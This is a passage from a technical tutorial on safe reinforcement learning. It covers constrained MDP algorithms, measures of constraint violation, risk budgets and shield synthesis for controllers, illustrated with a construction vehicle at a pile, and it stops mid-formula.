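*Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* (Zhou, Wei and Ying, 2023) uses the fact that few decisions need to be random. Its algorithm, PRI, first uses short runs of Triple-Q to eliminate actions that an optimal strategy doesn't need. At the pile, this should leave one action for every visit except the third. PRI then learns how often to use each of the remaining deterministic strategies, and combines them into one strategy that chooses randomly on the third visit.

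For problems that meet a technical condition called "well separated", the regret of PRI grows roughly as the square root of *K*, so quadrupling the number of runs cuts the average loss per run by about half. Zhou and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate for all such problems. The final strategy is near-optimal and, with high probability, meets the limit.

Learning a model of the transitions gives explicit estimates of how many runs are needed. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) finds that learning is no harder than in an unconstrained MDP if small violations of the limit are tolerated. If the final strategy may not exceed the limit at all, the required number of runs is inversely proportional to the square of the slack. Reducing the slack from 5% to 1% therefore multiplies the number of runs by 25.

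A third approach removes the oscillation. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, study methods that adjust action probabilities directly instead of deriving them from a Q-table. The methods add a bonus for randomness, which gives every λ a unique best strategy. At the pile, the probability of the third entry would then fall smoothly as λ passed 244. The proof covers the last strategy in training, and the number of updates needed to reach an error of ε grows as 1/ε^3.5. However, the bonus encourages some randomness at every visit, even when waiting is clearly better.

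*Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective* (2024) lists a version of Triple-Q for machines that run indefinitely. It has zero violation, and its regret grows as *T*^(5/6) over *T* steps.

### Which runs the limit covers

A proof of "zero violation" can apply to all of training, to the final strategy or to each training run, and these guarantees have very different practical value.

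Triple-Q's guarantee applies to the total violation over training, so runs below the limit can offset runs above it. If the vehicle alternates between strategies with a 0% and a 10% risk, its total violation of a 5% limit is zero, even though it exceeds the limit on every second mission. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) distinguishes this cumulative measure from "hard" violation, which counts only the excesses. Over 1,000 such missions, the hard violation is 25 (500 × 0.05). *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) calls the stricter measure "strong" violation.

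The cumulative measure remains in use. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) applies it but does not count the extra runs that its algorithm needs for exploration. For missions of 100 steps, the guarantee therefore covers one run in 201.

For a controller trained in simulation, only the final strategy matters, since simulated crashes harm nobody. PRI, the 2026 sample-complexity result and the method of Lu and colleagues all address this case. A mixture of stored strategies is a weaker solution because, as Lu and colleagues point out, it meets the limit only on average over the random choice of strategy. The strategy picked for a particular mission may exceed the limit considerably.

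A machine that learns on the site needs a limit on every run. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, guarantee, with high probability, that the strategy used in each run meets the limit in expectation. The learner must start with a strategy known to be safe, together with an upper bound *b* on its expected violations. Before each run, it calculates a pessimistic bound *w* on the violations of the strategy it would like to try. If *w* exceeds δ, it uses the safe strategy instead with probability

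$$\frac{w-\delta}{w-b}$$

Always waiting at the pile has *b* = 0. Before there are any data, the new strategy might crash every time, so *w* = 1 and the vehicle waits throughout the mission with probability 0.95. Even if every experiment ended in a crash, the overall risk would be 5%. Once *w* falls to 0.1 as data accumulate, the vehicle can try the new strategy on half of its missions.

Learning is slow if the initial safe strategy barely meets the limit, so Zuo and Stradi's algorithm first searches for a safer one while staying within the limit. They also cite a method that needs no initial safe strategy, but its guarantee allows some violations during the search. An engineer who can't specify a safe strategy for a real vehicle should probably not train it on the site.

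### Limits in games

When several machines learn, each may have its own limit, and violations depend on what all of them do. *Learning Stationary Correlated Equilibria in Constrained General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) models this by giving each player a second cost that depends on the state and all players' actions. In a constrained Nash equilibrium, no player can lower its own cost without breaking its limit.

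*Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves what it describes as the first convergence result for learning such equilibria with a finite amount of training. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2023) concerns games in which a single function tracks how much any player gains by changing its strategy. Such games can reasonably model a digger and a loader with a common goal.

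An equilibrium strategy keeps the vehicle within its limit only while the other players also play their equilibrium strategies. In the earlier game with simultaneous moves, the same strategy led to 2 or 10 collisions per 100 visits, depending on how often the other machine came. To guarantee at most 2 collisions per 100 visits whatever the other machine does, the engineer has to assume that it always comes, so the vehicle may enter on only 2% of visits.

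### Averages and rare disasters

The main objection to these limits is that they apply only to the average, so individual runs can still be very bad. For example, a vehicle that always enters and is repaired after each collision meets a limit of two expected collisions per mission, but it has more than two collisions on 32% of missions and five or more on 5%.

The engineer can instead limit the probability of more than 2 collisions. To do this, the engineer adds a count of past collisions to the state and assigns a violation cost of 1 only at the third collision. The expected value of that cost equals the probability of more than 2 collisions, so the same two tables and λ update can hold it below, say, 1%. This requires no new theory, but it does not limit how many collisions occur in the remaining 1% of missions.

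Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a risk measure that gives the average cost over a chosen worst fraction of runs. For the vehicle that always enters, the worst 5% of missions have about 5.4 collisions on average, so a CVaR limit of 2 would rule this strategy out. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the accumulated cost to the state and shows that different penalties for exceeding the limit reproduce CVaR, a probability limit or a worst-case limit.

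The engineer has to apply such a measure to the violations, not the reward. Geibel and Wysotzki found that the reward varied no more under a strategy that reached the error states as fast as possible than under one that reached the goal as fast as possible. Training a learner only to avoid variable rewards would therefore not favor the safe strategy.

The strictest approach stores the remaining budget in the state and never lets a run exceed it. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes a method by Sootla and colleagues in which the reward becomes minus infinity once a run exceeds the budget. With a budget of 2 collisions, the vehicle would keep entering until the second collision and wait on every later visit. A mission then takes about 127 time units on average instead of 100, but never has a third collision.

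A hard budget can also exclude useful strategies that take a small risk. *ProSh* therefore stores a budget of expected cost and enforces it with a shield. If even one collision is unacceptable, the hard budget is zero and the vehicle has to wait at every visit.

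## Blocking unsafe actions with a shield

A shield removes unsafe actions from the available choices, whereas penalties and limits only make them less attractive. The engineer computes the shield by solving a safety game. Such a game does not account for probabilities, so a 2% risk of collision counts the same as a 50% risk.

### Solving a safety game

For a model with finitely many states, the algorithm is short:

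1. Start with the set of all states that meet the safety requirement.
2. Delete every state in which each available action could lead out of the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round deletes nothing.
4. In each remaining state, allow exactly those actions whose possible next states all belong to the set.

*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* defines the outcome of the first three steps as the largest set *W* that satisfies

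$$W=\varphi\cap\{\,s \mid \exists a\;\forall s' : s\xrightarrow{a}s' \Rightarrow s'\in W\,\}$$

φ is the set of states that meet the requirement, and the arrow means that action *a* can lead from *s* to *s*′. A state belongs to *W* if it is safe itself and has at least one action that leads only to states in *W*.

Suppose the vehicle can take two routes from a gate to the pile. The long road has a place where the vehicle can stop and wait until the pile is free. The shortcut follows a muddy lane and then a ramp too steep for the vehicle to stop on, even if the other machine is at the pile.

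| State | Action | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | Wait | Gate |
| Gate | Long road | Pile |
| Gate | Short cut | Lane |
| Lane | Drive | Ramp |
| Lane | Brake | Lane, ramp |
| Ramp | Drive | Pile, collision |
| Ramp | Brake | Pile, collision |
| Pile | Leave | Gate |

The algorithm starts with every state except the collision. In the first round it deletes the ramp, because both actions there could end in a collision. The lane stays in the set, since its actions lead only to the lane and the ramp, and the ramp was still in the set when the round began. In the second round the algorithm deletes the lane, because the vehicle might slide onto the ramp even if it brakes. In the third round it deletes nothing. The shield allows the vehicle to wait or take the long road at the gate, and to leave at the pile.

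The shield blocks the shortcut three moves before the earliest possible crash. A rule that checked only the next move would let the vehicle drive down the lane and onto the ramp, where it has no safe action left.

Every state the algorithm keeps has at least one allowed action, so a shielded vehicle that starts in such a state always has a safe action. If the algorithm deletes the starting state, no strategy can guarantee safety, and the engineer has to change the machine, the requirement or the model.

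The result is also the most permissive safe strategy, which allows every action that any safe strategy could use. The actions left to a learner depend on how detailed the model is. In the basic pile example, the shield allows only waiting. If the model includes the variable `near`, which records whether the other machine is close, the shield blocks entering only on the risky visits. A learner that minimises time within this shield finds the safe strategy that takes 120 time units instead of 200.

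### Requirements that depend on the past

Some requirements depend on more than the present moment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a 100-litre water tank with a valve. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open. The tank must not overflow or run dry. The valve must also stay in each new position for at least three seconds, to limit wear.

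The shield needs a record of when the valve last moved to apply the valve rule. Alshiekh and colleagues keep this record with an automaton, as in the product games for temporal logic, and describe the possible changes in water level with a second automaton. The combined game has 602 states.

The solution forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres and any level above 99 litres counts as unsafe in the model. The valve also has to stay open until the level reaches 4 litres, because closing it for three seconds can lose 3 litres. The engineer specified only the safe range and the three-second rule, and the algorithm derived both thresholds.

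Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield interferes as little as possible. For every action it blocks, there is an environment consistent with the model in which that action could lead to a violation whatever the controller does next. The proof that the shield is safe also covers only environments consistent with the model. If more than 2 litres per second can flow into the real tank, the threshold of 93 is too high.

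### Why a guard is not a shield

An engineer can also block actions by writing guards into the model, but a guard does not guarantee that the controller has a safe alternative.

A natural guard at the pile would forbid moving off the ramp while the other machine is in the way. A vehicle on the ramp would then have no permitted action. In simulation the run would stop there and record no collisions, but a real vehicle would keep rolling. The guard that prevents the crash belongs on the short cut at the gate, and the engineer has to solve the game by hand to find it.

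Guards on the environment's actions can hide danger completely. If the modeller specifies that the other machine never comes while the vehicle is at the pile, the requirement holds by assumption, and the shield will allow the vehicle to enter at any time.

### Shielding during or after learning

In pre-shielding, the learner chooses only among allowed actions throughout training. In post-shielding, it trains without a shield, and a shield corrects the finished strategy when the machine is in use. Alshiekh and colleagues use the similar terms "preemptive" and "post-posed" for a different distinction. A preemptive shield gives the learner a list of safe actions, while a post-posed shield replaces the learner's chosen action if it is unsafe. Either kind can operate during training.

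A preemptive shield removes actions from an MDP, which leaves a smaller MDP, so the usual convergence theorem for Q-learning still applies. The learner has to observe the state of the shield's memory as well as the state of the machine. In the water tank, for example, its observations must include the time since the valve last moved.

Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways to score an action that the shield rejects and replaces during training. The learner can assign it a penalty or credit it with the reward that the safe replacement earned. With the second option, the final strategy may well prefer unsafe actions, since the shield has always replaced them with safe ones. In both cases, the shield must stay in place after training. Convergence also requires a fixed rule for choosing replacements.

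In the gate example, post-shielding can also keep the vehicle waiting forever. Suppose the short cut takes 2 time units, the long road takes 4 and each wait takes 1. A learner trained without a shield to minimize only time gives the short cut a value of about 2 and the long road a value of 4. Waiting gets a value of about 3, because that includes taking the short cut afterwards. When the shield rejects the short cut, it substitutes waiting, which has the next-lowest value. After each wait, the short cut still has the lowest value, so the shield substitutes waiting again.

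If the shield instead picked at random between the two safe actions, the vehicle would wait once on average before taking the long road. With pre-shielding, the value of waiting is 1 + 4 = 5, because the long road is the only way to reach the pile. The vehicle therefore takes the long road immediately.

Alshiekh and colleagues let the learner rank several actions, and the shield picks the highest-ranked safe one. This works better if the shield is active during training, because the values used to rank the actions then reflect the shield's corrections. In a 15-by-9 grid where a robot had to avoid walls and a moving opponent, only the shielded learner that ranked three actions and received no penalty for corrections found the shortest route.

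In these experiments, every shield with a reported computation time took about two seconds or less to compute, and the shielded learners performed at least as well as the unshielded ones. For the water tank, tabular Q-learning found an optimal strategy with or without a shield, but it did so much sooner with one. In a driving task with a neural network, the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training.

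The main advantage of post-shielding is that it works with an existing controller. If a safety rule changes, the engineer can often recompute the shield without changing the controller.

### One model, two readings

Uppaal Stratego can compute a shield and then use learning to optimize a strategy within it, using the same model for both steps. It treats the environment as an opponent when computing the shield and as random when learning the strategy. The safety guarantee still holds in the random environment, because the opponent could have made any choice that the random environment makes.

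UPPAAL demonstrates this with cruise control. A car called Ego follows a car called Front and must keep the distance between them above 5. Once per second, Ego decides whether to accelerate, keep its speed or slow down, and it has to decide before Front does. If Ego chooses at random, the distance falls to 5 or less within 100 seconds in about 85% of runs.

The first query computes the shield:

`strategy safe = control: A[] distance > 5`

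`control` means that the strategy must win against every choice Front can make, and `A[]` means "on all runs, at all times". UPPAAL also calculated the smallest distance that can occur under `safe` for each relative speed. When the cars are approaching each other, this distance grows with the square of the closing speed, as braking distances do.

The shield does not make Ego follow Front closely, and a car that stays at home or drives backwards also satisfies the requirement. The second query therefore minimises the accumulated distance `D`, using only actions that `safe` permits:

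`strategy safeFast = minE(D) [<=100] : <> time >= 100 under safe`

The average distance falls from 138 under `safe` to 24 under `safeFast`. For the pile, the first query could be `strategy safe = control: A[] not Vehicle.Collided`, and the engineer would add `under safe` to the time-minimising query.

Learning uses differential equations for the cars' speeds and distance, but Uppaal's game solver cannot handle these, so it uses whole-number approximations updated once per second. In Uppaal simulations, these approximations matched the exact values at each full second.

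The distance between the cars can be smaller during a second than at its start or end. If the cars are closing at speed 1 at the start and separating at speed 1 at the end, the distance falls by 0.25 and then recovers. The required margin of 5 makes this dip harmless here, but a model with a smaller margin would need a shorter time step.

### Guaranteeing a deadline

A deadline can also be a safety requirement. In one UPPAAL example, a traveller must get from Aalborg to Sydney within 60 minutes. A bike takes between 42 and 45 minutes. A car takes up to 20 minutes in light traffic, but there is a 1 in 11 chance of heavy traffic, which can stretch the trip to 140 minutes. A train is fairly fast, but it is cancelled 1 time in 11.

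| Strategy | Average trip | Arrives within 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 28 minutes | About 97% |
| Learned for speed only | 15.4 minutes | About 94% |
| Random choice within the shield | 33 minutes | Always |
| Learned for speed within the shield | 22.4 minutes | Always |

The fastest strategy is to take the car, which sometimes means arriving very late. The last strategy is to try the train and switch to the bike if necessary while there is still time. The guarantee adds 7 minutes on average compared with the fastest strategy. Without learning inside the shield, it would add almost 18 minutes.

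David, Jensen and colleagues, in *On Time with Minimal Expected Cost!*, introduced this combination of a worst-case deadline and a low expected cost in 2014. Their opening example is small enough to solve by hand. A job has two steps. The first takes between 0 and 100 time units, with every duration equally likely, and costs nothing. The controller then chooses one of three ways to do the second step:

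| Option | Duration | Cost per time unit | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 20 to 140 | 2 | 160 |
| Medium | 60 to 120 | 3 | 270 |
| Reliable | 90 to 100 | 4 | 380 |

Without a deadline, the controller should always choose the cheap option. If the whole job must finish within 210 time units, the cheap option is safe only if the first step took at most 70, since the second could take 140. The medium option is safe up to 90, and the reliable option is always safe. Choosing the cheapest safe option each time gives an expected cost of

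$$0.7\times160+0.2\times270+0.1\times380=204.$$

A game solver that stops at the first winning strategy it finds can return "always choose the reliable option", which meets the deadline at a cost of 380. The most permissive strategy allows each of the three options for as long as it is safe, so the learner can find the strategy that costs 204. In simulation, the learned strategies cost between 203.7 and 206.3. These figures are averages of sampled runs, so they can fall slightly below 204.

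David and colleagues used a learner that simulated a batch of runs, kept the ones that performed best and made the choices in those runs more likely. This was not yet Q-learning, but the shield restricted every batch, so the safety guarantee did not depend on the learning method.

They also tried larger scheduling problems, in which several processes compete for resources. For two of these, they computed the tightest deadline that any strategy could guarantee and learned strategies with and without that guarantee. The lowest cost found was about 25% higher with the guarantee in one problem and 73% higher in the other. A slightly later deadline might have allowed a much lower cost, but they did not test one.

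### Shields for continuous motion

The deletion algorithm needs a finite list of states, but a position or a speed can take infinitely many values. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* divides the range of values into a grid and treats each cell as one state of the game. An action leads from one cell to another if it can take at least one point in the first cell to the second. The game therefore includes every real movement, so a strategy that wins the game is safe for the real system.

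Calculating these transitions exactly is often impossible, because for many nonlinear systems no algorithm can always decide whether one cell can reach another. The paper approximates them by placing evenly spaced points in each cell, simulating each action from each point for one control period, and recording the cells in which the simulations end. The engineer can either sample random effects too or always use their worst value.

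The paper's main example is a bouncing ball that a player must keep in motion with as few hits as possible. With four values each for height and speed, every cell has 16 sample points. A grid of 3.6 million cells with two actions therefore requires about 115 million short simulations.

Sampling can miss a transition. Suppose that in 1% of a cell's area, not hitting the ball lets it come to rest. If no sample point lies in that 1%, the algorithm records the action as safe and the shield allows it. The error can spread, because the algorithm may then also treat other cells that depend on this one as safe. The grid, by contrast, makes the shield too cautious, because one dangerous point rules out an action for the whole cell.

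A sampled shield therefore has no proof of safety, so its developers had to test it. They let a controller choose actions at random, with the shield correcting it, for a million runs. They used random actions because a trained controller might rarely attempt anything dangerous and would then hardly test the shield. For comparison, they computed shields with JuliaReach, a tool that calculates a set guaranteed to contain all possible next states.

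| Method | Cells | Computing time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, 2 points per dimension | 0.9 million | 1 min 50 s | Test found an unsafe run |
| Sampling, 4 points per dimension | 0.9 million | 2 min 14 s | No unsafe run found |
| Sampling, 4 points per dimension | 3.6 million | 19 min | No unsafe run found |
| JuliaReach, time step 0.002 | 3.6 million | 24 h 30 min | No safe strategy found |
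| JuliaReach, time step 0.001 | 3.6 million | 41 h 5 min | Safe by construction |

On the same grid, computing the proved shield took about 130 times as long as computing the sampled shield with four points per dimension. The two shields largely agreed, though the proved one was slightly more cautious. A million runs without a violation are enough to conclude with 99% confidence that the probability of a safe run is above 99.999%, but they don't guarantee that the next run will be safe.

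A shield can pass this kind of test even if the algorithm missed some transitions when computing it, as happened with a voltage converter. On a coarse grid with two sample points per dimension, the algorithm produced a shield that passed. With three or four points, it found additional transitions and concluded that no safe strategy existed on that grid. The first shield may still have been safe, since a coarse grid exaggerates danger, but the test alone could not establish that. An engineer should therefore increase the number of sample points and check that the shield hardly changes.

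### Shields against penalties

*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* also compares shields with penalties on five models. Besides the bouncing ball, these are:

- a random walk, in which the controller chooses between slow, cheap steps and fast, expensive ones to cross a line in time;
- cruise control;
- a converter that must keep its output within 0.5 volts of 15 volts, with as little switching as possible;
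- an oil pump that must keep the volume in a tank between two limits, and preferably low.

The researchers trained controllers with no shield, with a post-shield and with a pre-shield. For the first two groups, they used penalties of 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 per violation during training. They repeated each training and test ten times, with 1,000 test runs per repetition, and excluded the penalties from the costs they reported.

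Without a shield, controllers trained with low penalties had the lowest average costs, but they violated the requirements. Higher penalties made the controllers safer but did not guarantee safety. One strategy, trained with a penalty of 1,000 for letting the ball come to rest, used about 48 hits in 120 seconds and was still unsafe. No unsafe runs occurred in tests with the shields chosen for this comparison.

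Pre-shielded controllers had lower costs than post-shielded ones. The paper gives detailed figures for cruise control, where the cost measures how far the car falls behind. The researchers tried several ways of choosing among safe actions when the post-shield intervened and more than one was available. They had trained the underlying controller on 12,000 runs with a penalty of 10.

| Controller | Cost | Interventions |
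|---|---|---|
| Post-shield, random safe action | 11,371 | 13.50 |
| Post-shield, fewest interventions | 11,791 | 11.43 |
| Post-shield, lowest cost | 10,768 | 17.43 |
| Post-shield, learner's preferred safe action | 11,493 | 14.55 |
| Pre-shield | 6,912 | Not applicable |

The pre-shielded controller's cost was 39% below the random baseline. Optimising the post-shield's choices reduced the cost by only 5%, so most of the loss must come from the strategy that the shield was correcting. The researchers suggest that this strategy may depend on unsafe actions, and that its other choices no longer fit once the shield blocks those actions.

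Following the learner's preferences made the cost about 1% higher than choosing at random. (The paper's table lists a 1.1% decrease, but the costs beside it show an increase.) The vehicle at the gate shows how this can happen, because its preference for waiting made sense only if it could then take the short cut.

These results favour pre-shielding whenever the engineer can retrain the controller. They do not show that the loss in performance from a shield is always small. An unshielded controller can perform better by taking risks that a shield rules out, so a fair comparison is between a shielded controller and other safe controllers.

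### Keeping the grid small

Each added variable multiplies the number of cells, so a shield should include only the variables that affect safety. To keep a pole balanced on a cart, for instance, a shield needs the pole's angle and rotation speed but not the cart's position.

A better choice of coordinates can also reduce the number of cells. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, give the example of a point that circles an obstacle at a constant distance. The point never hits the obstacle, but a square grid fits circular paths badly. Some cells near the obstacle contain both safe and unsafe positions, so the algorithm deletes them. It then deletes the cells that lead to the deleted ones, and on a coarse grid it eventually deletes every cell.

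If the grid instead uses the angle and the distance from the centre, the distance stays the same as the point moves. Cells outside the obstacle then never lead to cells that touch it, so the algorithm can stop after marking the obstacle.

For the bouncing ball, the corresponding constant is mechanical energy, which stays the same during flight and changes when the ball bounces or the player hits it. Brorholt and colleagues replaced height with energy and kept speed. The grid shrank from 520,000 cells to 650, and computing the shield took 1.3 seconds. They compare this with the earlier 19 minutes, although that time appears to be for the grid of 3.6 million cells.

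Coarse cells can also block useful actions. In a satellite model with several obstacles, the shield from the original grid wrongly ruled out a large area around the central obstacle. A controller trained within that shield scored 0.786 for reaching targets, compared with 1.499 for one trained within the shield from the transformed grid. The original grid had 176,400 cells and took 2 minutes and 41 seconds, while the transformed grid had 27,300 and took 10 seconds.

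Finding suitable coordinates takes some knowledge of the system. For the pole on a cart, Brorholt and colleagues knew of no useful constant, so they ran the deletion algorithm for only three rounds on a coarse grid, fitted a curve to the resulting rough boundary, and measured the rotation speed relative to that curve. This reduced the grid from 900 cells to 400, a much smaller gain.

### Separate shields for several machines

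Each additional machine adds variables, so a single shield for a whole site soon becomes too large. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, instead compute a small shield for each machine. Their main example is a line of ten cars. The front car drives freely, and each of the other nine must stay between 0 and 200 metres behind the car ahead. Each car observes only its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the distance between them.

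Without an assumption about the car behind, no such shield exists for a car in the middle of the line. The car behind might hit it and bring it to a standstill, after which it could no longer control its distance to the car ahead. Each car's shield therefore assumes that the car behind will not crash into it. The shield of the car behind guarantees this.

Such assumptions must not be circular. If the digger's shield assumed that the loader always gives way, and the loader's shield assumed the same of the digger, both machines could drive to the pile at once. Brorholt and colleagues therefore put the machines in order and let each shield rely only on guarantees from earlier ones. For the cars, the order starts with the last car in the line, which has no car behind it. They prove that the separate shields together satisfy the requirement for the whole line, without communication between the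 cars.

With only three cars, the computation of a single joint shield was less than 3% complete after 12 hours. When the researchers lowered the maximum distance to 50 metres, the joint shield took 78 minutes to compute and the separate ones took 3 seconds. For the full 200 metres, one car's shield took 6.5 seconds, and all nine controlled cars could use a copy of it.

The order also helps with learning because no car has to react to the one behind it, so the researchers could train the cars one at a time from front to back. A single learner for all nine had to choose among 3⁹, or 19,683, combinations of accelerations, and it barely improved on random driving, which had an average cost of 71,871. Training the cars separately reduced the cost to as little as 26,435.

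They also trained neural networks without a shield, using MAPPO, an established method for training several learners, and a penalty of 1,600 for every step in an unsafe state. The best result had a cost of only 16,854, but its cars drove very close together, at the risk of a crash. Other training runs often ended with costs above 100,000, mostly because of penalties.

Separate shields can block combinations of actions that would be safe if the machines coordinated, which may reduce performance. The engineer also has to find suitable guarantees by hand. This was straightforward in a second example, a chemical plant with ten production units, where each unit only had to guarantee that its storage tank would neither overflow nor run dry. The shields took less than a second to compute.

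### Requirements that something must happen

A vehicle that waits at the gate forever satisfies every safety requirement in this section except a deadline. An engineer may therefore also want to require that the vehicle eventually reach the pile. This kind of condition is called a liveness requirement, and it is harder to enforce than a safety requirement.

For a safety requirement, the shield can allow every action that some safe strategy uses. This does not work for the requirement "eventually reach the pile". A strategy that waits any finite number of times before leaving is acceptable, so a shield that allowed everything these strategies do would always allow one more wait, and the vehicle might never leave. Observing the vehicle cannot show that the requirement has been violated either, since a vehicle that has not left yet may still do so.

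*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) presents a post-shield that handles liveness as well as safety. It covers all ω-regular requirements, which include everything expressible in linear temporal logic. The shield uses a strategy template, a compact description of many winning strategies that records where the controller must eventually make progress. To compute the template, the engineer needs to know which transitions are possible but not their probabilities.

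The shield works with a learned strategy that gives each action a probability. It sets the probability of unsafe actions to zero and shifts some of the remaining probability towards actions that make progress. The operator can change the size of this shift while the machine is running by adjusting an enforcement parameter. For example, a larger shift could make a robot with a nearly empty battery head directly for the charger, while a smaller one could let a robot with a full battery follow its learned strategy more closely.

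Anand and colleagues prove that a small enough parameter keeps the expected reward as close as desired to that of the best unshielded strategy. The result holds if the robot can get from any state in the winning region to any other. They demonstrate the method with a simulated robot on a grid, where the user can add walls and new target cells during a run.

"Eventually" still gives no time limit, and a low setting can postpone progress for a long time. A deadline is more useful for most machines, and it turns the condition back into a safety requirement that Uppaal Stratego can enforce. With 100 visits of 2 time units each and a deadline of 250, the shield would let the vehicle idle for 50 time units in total and then block further idling.

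## Shields for uncertain or unknown models

A safety game has no winning strategy if even waiting carries a small risk, such as 0.01% per visit because of a worn sensor. The deletion algorithm then removes every state with visits still to make, even though waiting is safer than entering, which carries a 2% risk. A probabilistic shield can distinguish between the two actions because it uses the probabilities that the game leaves out.

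### Thresholds on the risk of an action

For each action, the shield needs the lowest probability of a later violation that any strategy could achieve after taking it:

$$r(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\rho(s')$$

Here ρ(*s*′) is 1 if *s*′ is a violation, 0 if the mission has ended safely, and otherwise the lowest value of *r* among the actions available in *s*′. With the worn sensor and 100 visits left, the risk is 1.0% for waiting and 3.0% for entering, assuming the vehicle waits at every later visit. A 2% threshold would allow only waiting, and a 5% threshold would allow both actions.

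Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues brought such shields to reinforcement learning in 2020. *TEMPEST* (Pranger, Könighofer and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that computes them, with a choice of two thresholds. Both use an action's safety-value, the highest achievable probability of staying safe for a given number of steps after taking it. An absolute threshold blocks every action whose safety-value is below a fixed number, such as 0.95, while a relative threshold blocks those below a fixed fraction of the highest safety-value in that state.

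An absolute threshold can leave the controller with no permitted action. Suppose a vehicle on the steep ramp collides with probability 30% if it brakes and 40% if it drives on. A 5% limit on risk rules out both. A relative threshold always permits at least the safest action. With a fraction of 0.9, an action's probability of avoiding a collision must be at least 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so the vehicle may brake (0.7) but not drive on (0.6).

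The same fraction is very lenient when a safe alternative exists. If waiting has a safety-value of 0.9999, the shield allows any action with a risk of up to 10%, about 1,000 times the risk of waiting. Pranger and colleagues used a fraction of 0.9 and a look-ahead of 14 steps for robots in a model warehouse with up to 186,624 states. They report the computation time but not how often the robots collided.

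### Risk per decision and risk per mission

More seriously, neither kind of threshold limits the risk that accumulates over repeated decisions, even at the ordinary pile, where waiting is harmless. Entering once and then always waiting carries a 2% risk, so a 5% threshold allows the vehicle to enter. At the next visit, the shield repeats the calculation and gets 2% again. A learner that minimises time therefore enters at all 100 visits and collides on about 87% of missions, even though every decision met the threshold.

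Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that their shield ignores the risk a run has already taken, a limitation they accept to keep the computation manageable.

One fix is to divide the mission's limit among its steps. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) gives each step its own threshold and requires the thresholds to add up to no more than the limit. Splitting 5% evenly over 100 visits allows 0.05% per visit. The vehicle is then never allowed to enter, although entering on two visits would carry a risk of only 3.96%. Goodall and Belardinelli say the even split is typically too conservative.

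The theorem states that such thresholds keep the whole mission within the limit if the backup strategy, which takes over when the shield blocks an action, would also stay within it if used alone. The proof has a gap because it does not count the risk that the backup takes before the shield approves its first action. Suppose every action on the first visit carries a 4.9% risk, waiting is harmless after that, and entering carries a 0.049% risk on each later visit. The backup alone stays below 5%, and every action the shield approves stays below 0.05%, but a vehicle that enters whenever the shield allows it has a total risk of 9.4%. An engineer can close the gap by subtracting the backup's risk from the limit and dividing only the remainder.

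### Tracking the remaining budget

A less wasteful repair adds the remaining risk budget to the state. If the vehicle has a budget *x* and survives an action with an immediate collision risk *p*, its new budget is

$$x'=\frac{x-p}{1-p}.$$

The division accounts for the runs that have already ended in a collision and need no further budget. Starting from 5%, the vehicle has 3.06% left after one entry and 1.08% after two. A third entry would use 2%, so the vehicle can enter again only with probability 1.08/2, or 0.54. This strategy is optimal for a 5% limit. The Lagrangian method could reach it only by averaging over an oscillation.

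At each step, the shield must subtract only the immediate risk from the budget. Goodall and Belardinelli warn that subtracting the risk of the whole remaining mission each time counts the same future risk repeatedly. With the worn sensor, five waits would then use up almost the entire 5% budget, although the vehicle had taken a risk of only 0.05%.

### ProSh: a learned estimate of the lowest risk

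These calculations require known probabilities. *ProSh* replaces them with a safety critic, a second set of Q-values that estimates the lowest expected future cost of violations after each action. The learner observes the budget *x* as part of the state. It proposes a probability for each action, together with a share of the budget that the action may use. The shield then corrects the whole distribution before the machine draws an action from it:

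1. If an action's share is below the critic's estimate for that action, the shield raises it to the estimate.
2. The shield averages the shares, weighted by the probabilities of the actions. If the average *t* is no more than *x*, it leaves the probabilities alone.
3. If *t* is too high, the shield moves some probability to the backup action, which is the action with the lowest estimate, *q*. Without discounting, the probability it moves is λ = (*t* − *x*)/(*t* − *q*).
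4. If *x* is below even *q*, the shield chooses the backup action with certainty.

At the third visit, 1.08% is left. If the learner selects entering, *t* = 2%, while waiting has *q* = 0. The shield therefore makes the vehicle wait with probability 0.46 and enter with probability 0.54.

ProSh handles unspent budget slightly differently from the formula above. After an entry that uses 2% of a 5% budget, it passes the remaining 3% to every possible outcome, including the collision, where the budget has no use. Two entries then leave 1% instead of 1.08%, the vehicle enters on the third visit with probability 0.5, and the mission's risk is 4.92%. The paper's proof that the shield preserves the best achievable reward covers only deterministic environments, where no budget is lost this way. The paper suggests that a learner for random environments could also estimate which outcomes the budget would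 be most useful in.

The safety guarantee applies to random environments as well. If the budget at the start is *x*₀, the expected discounted cost of violations is at most

$$x_0+\frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma},$$

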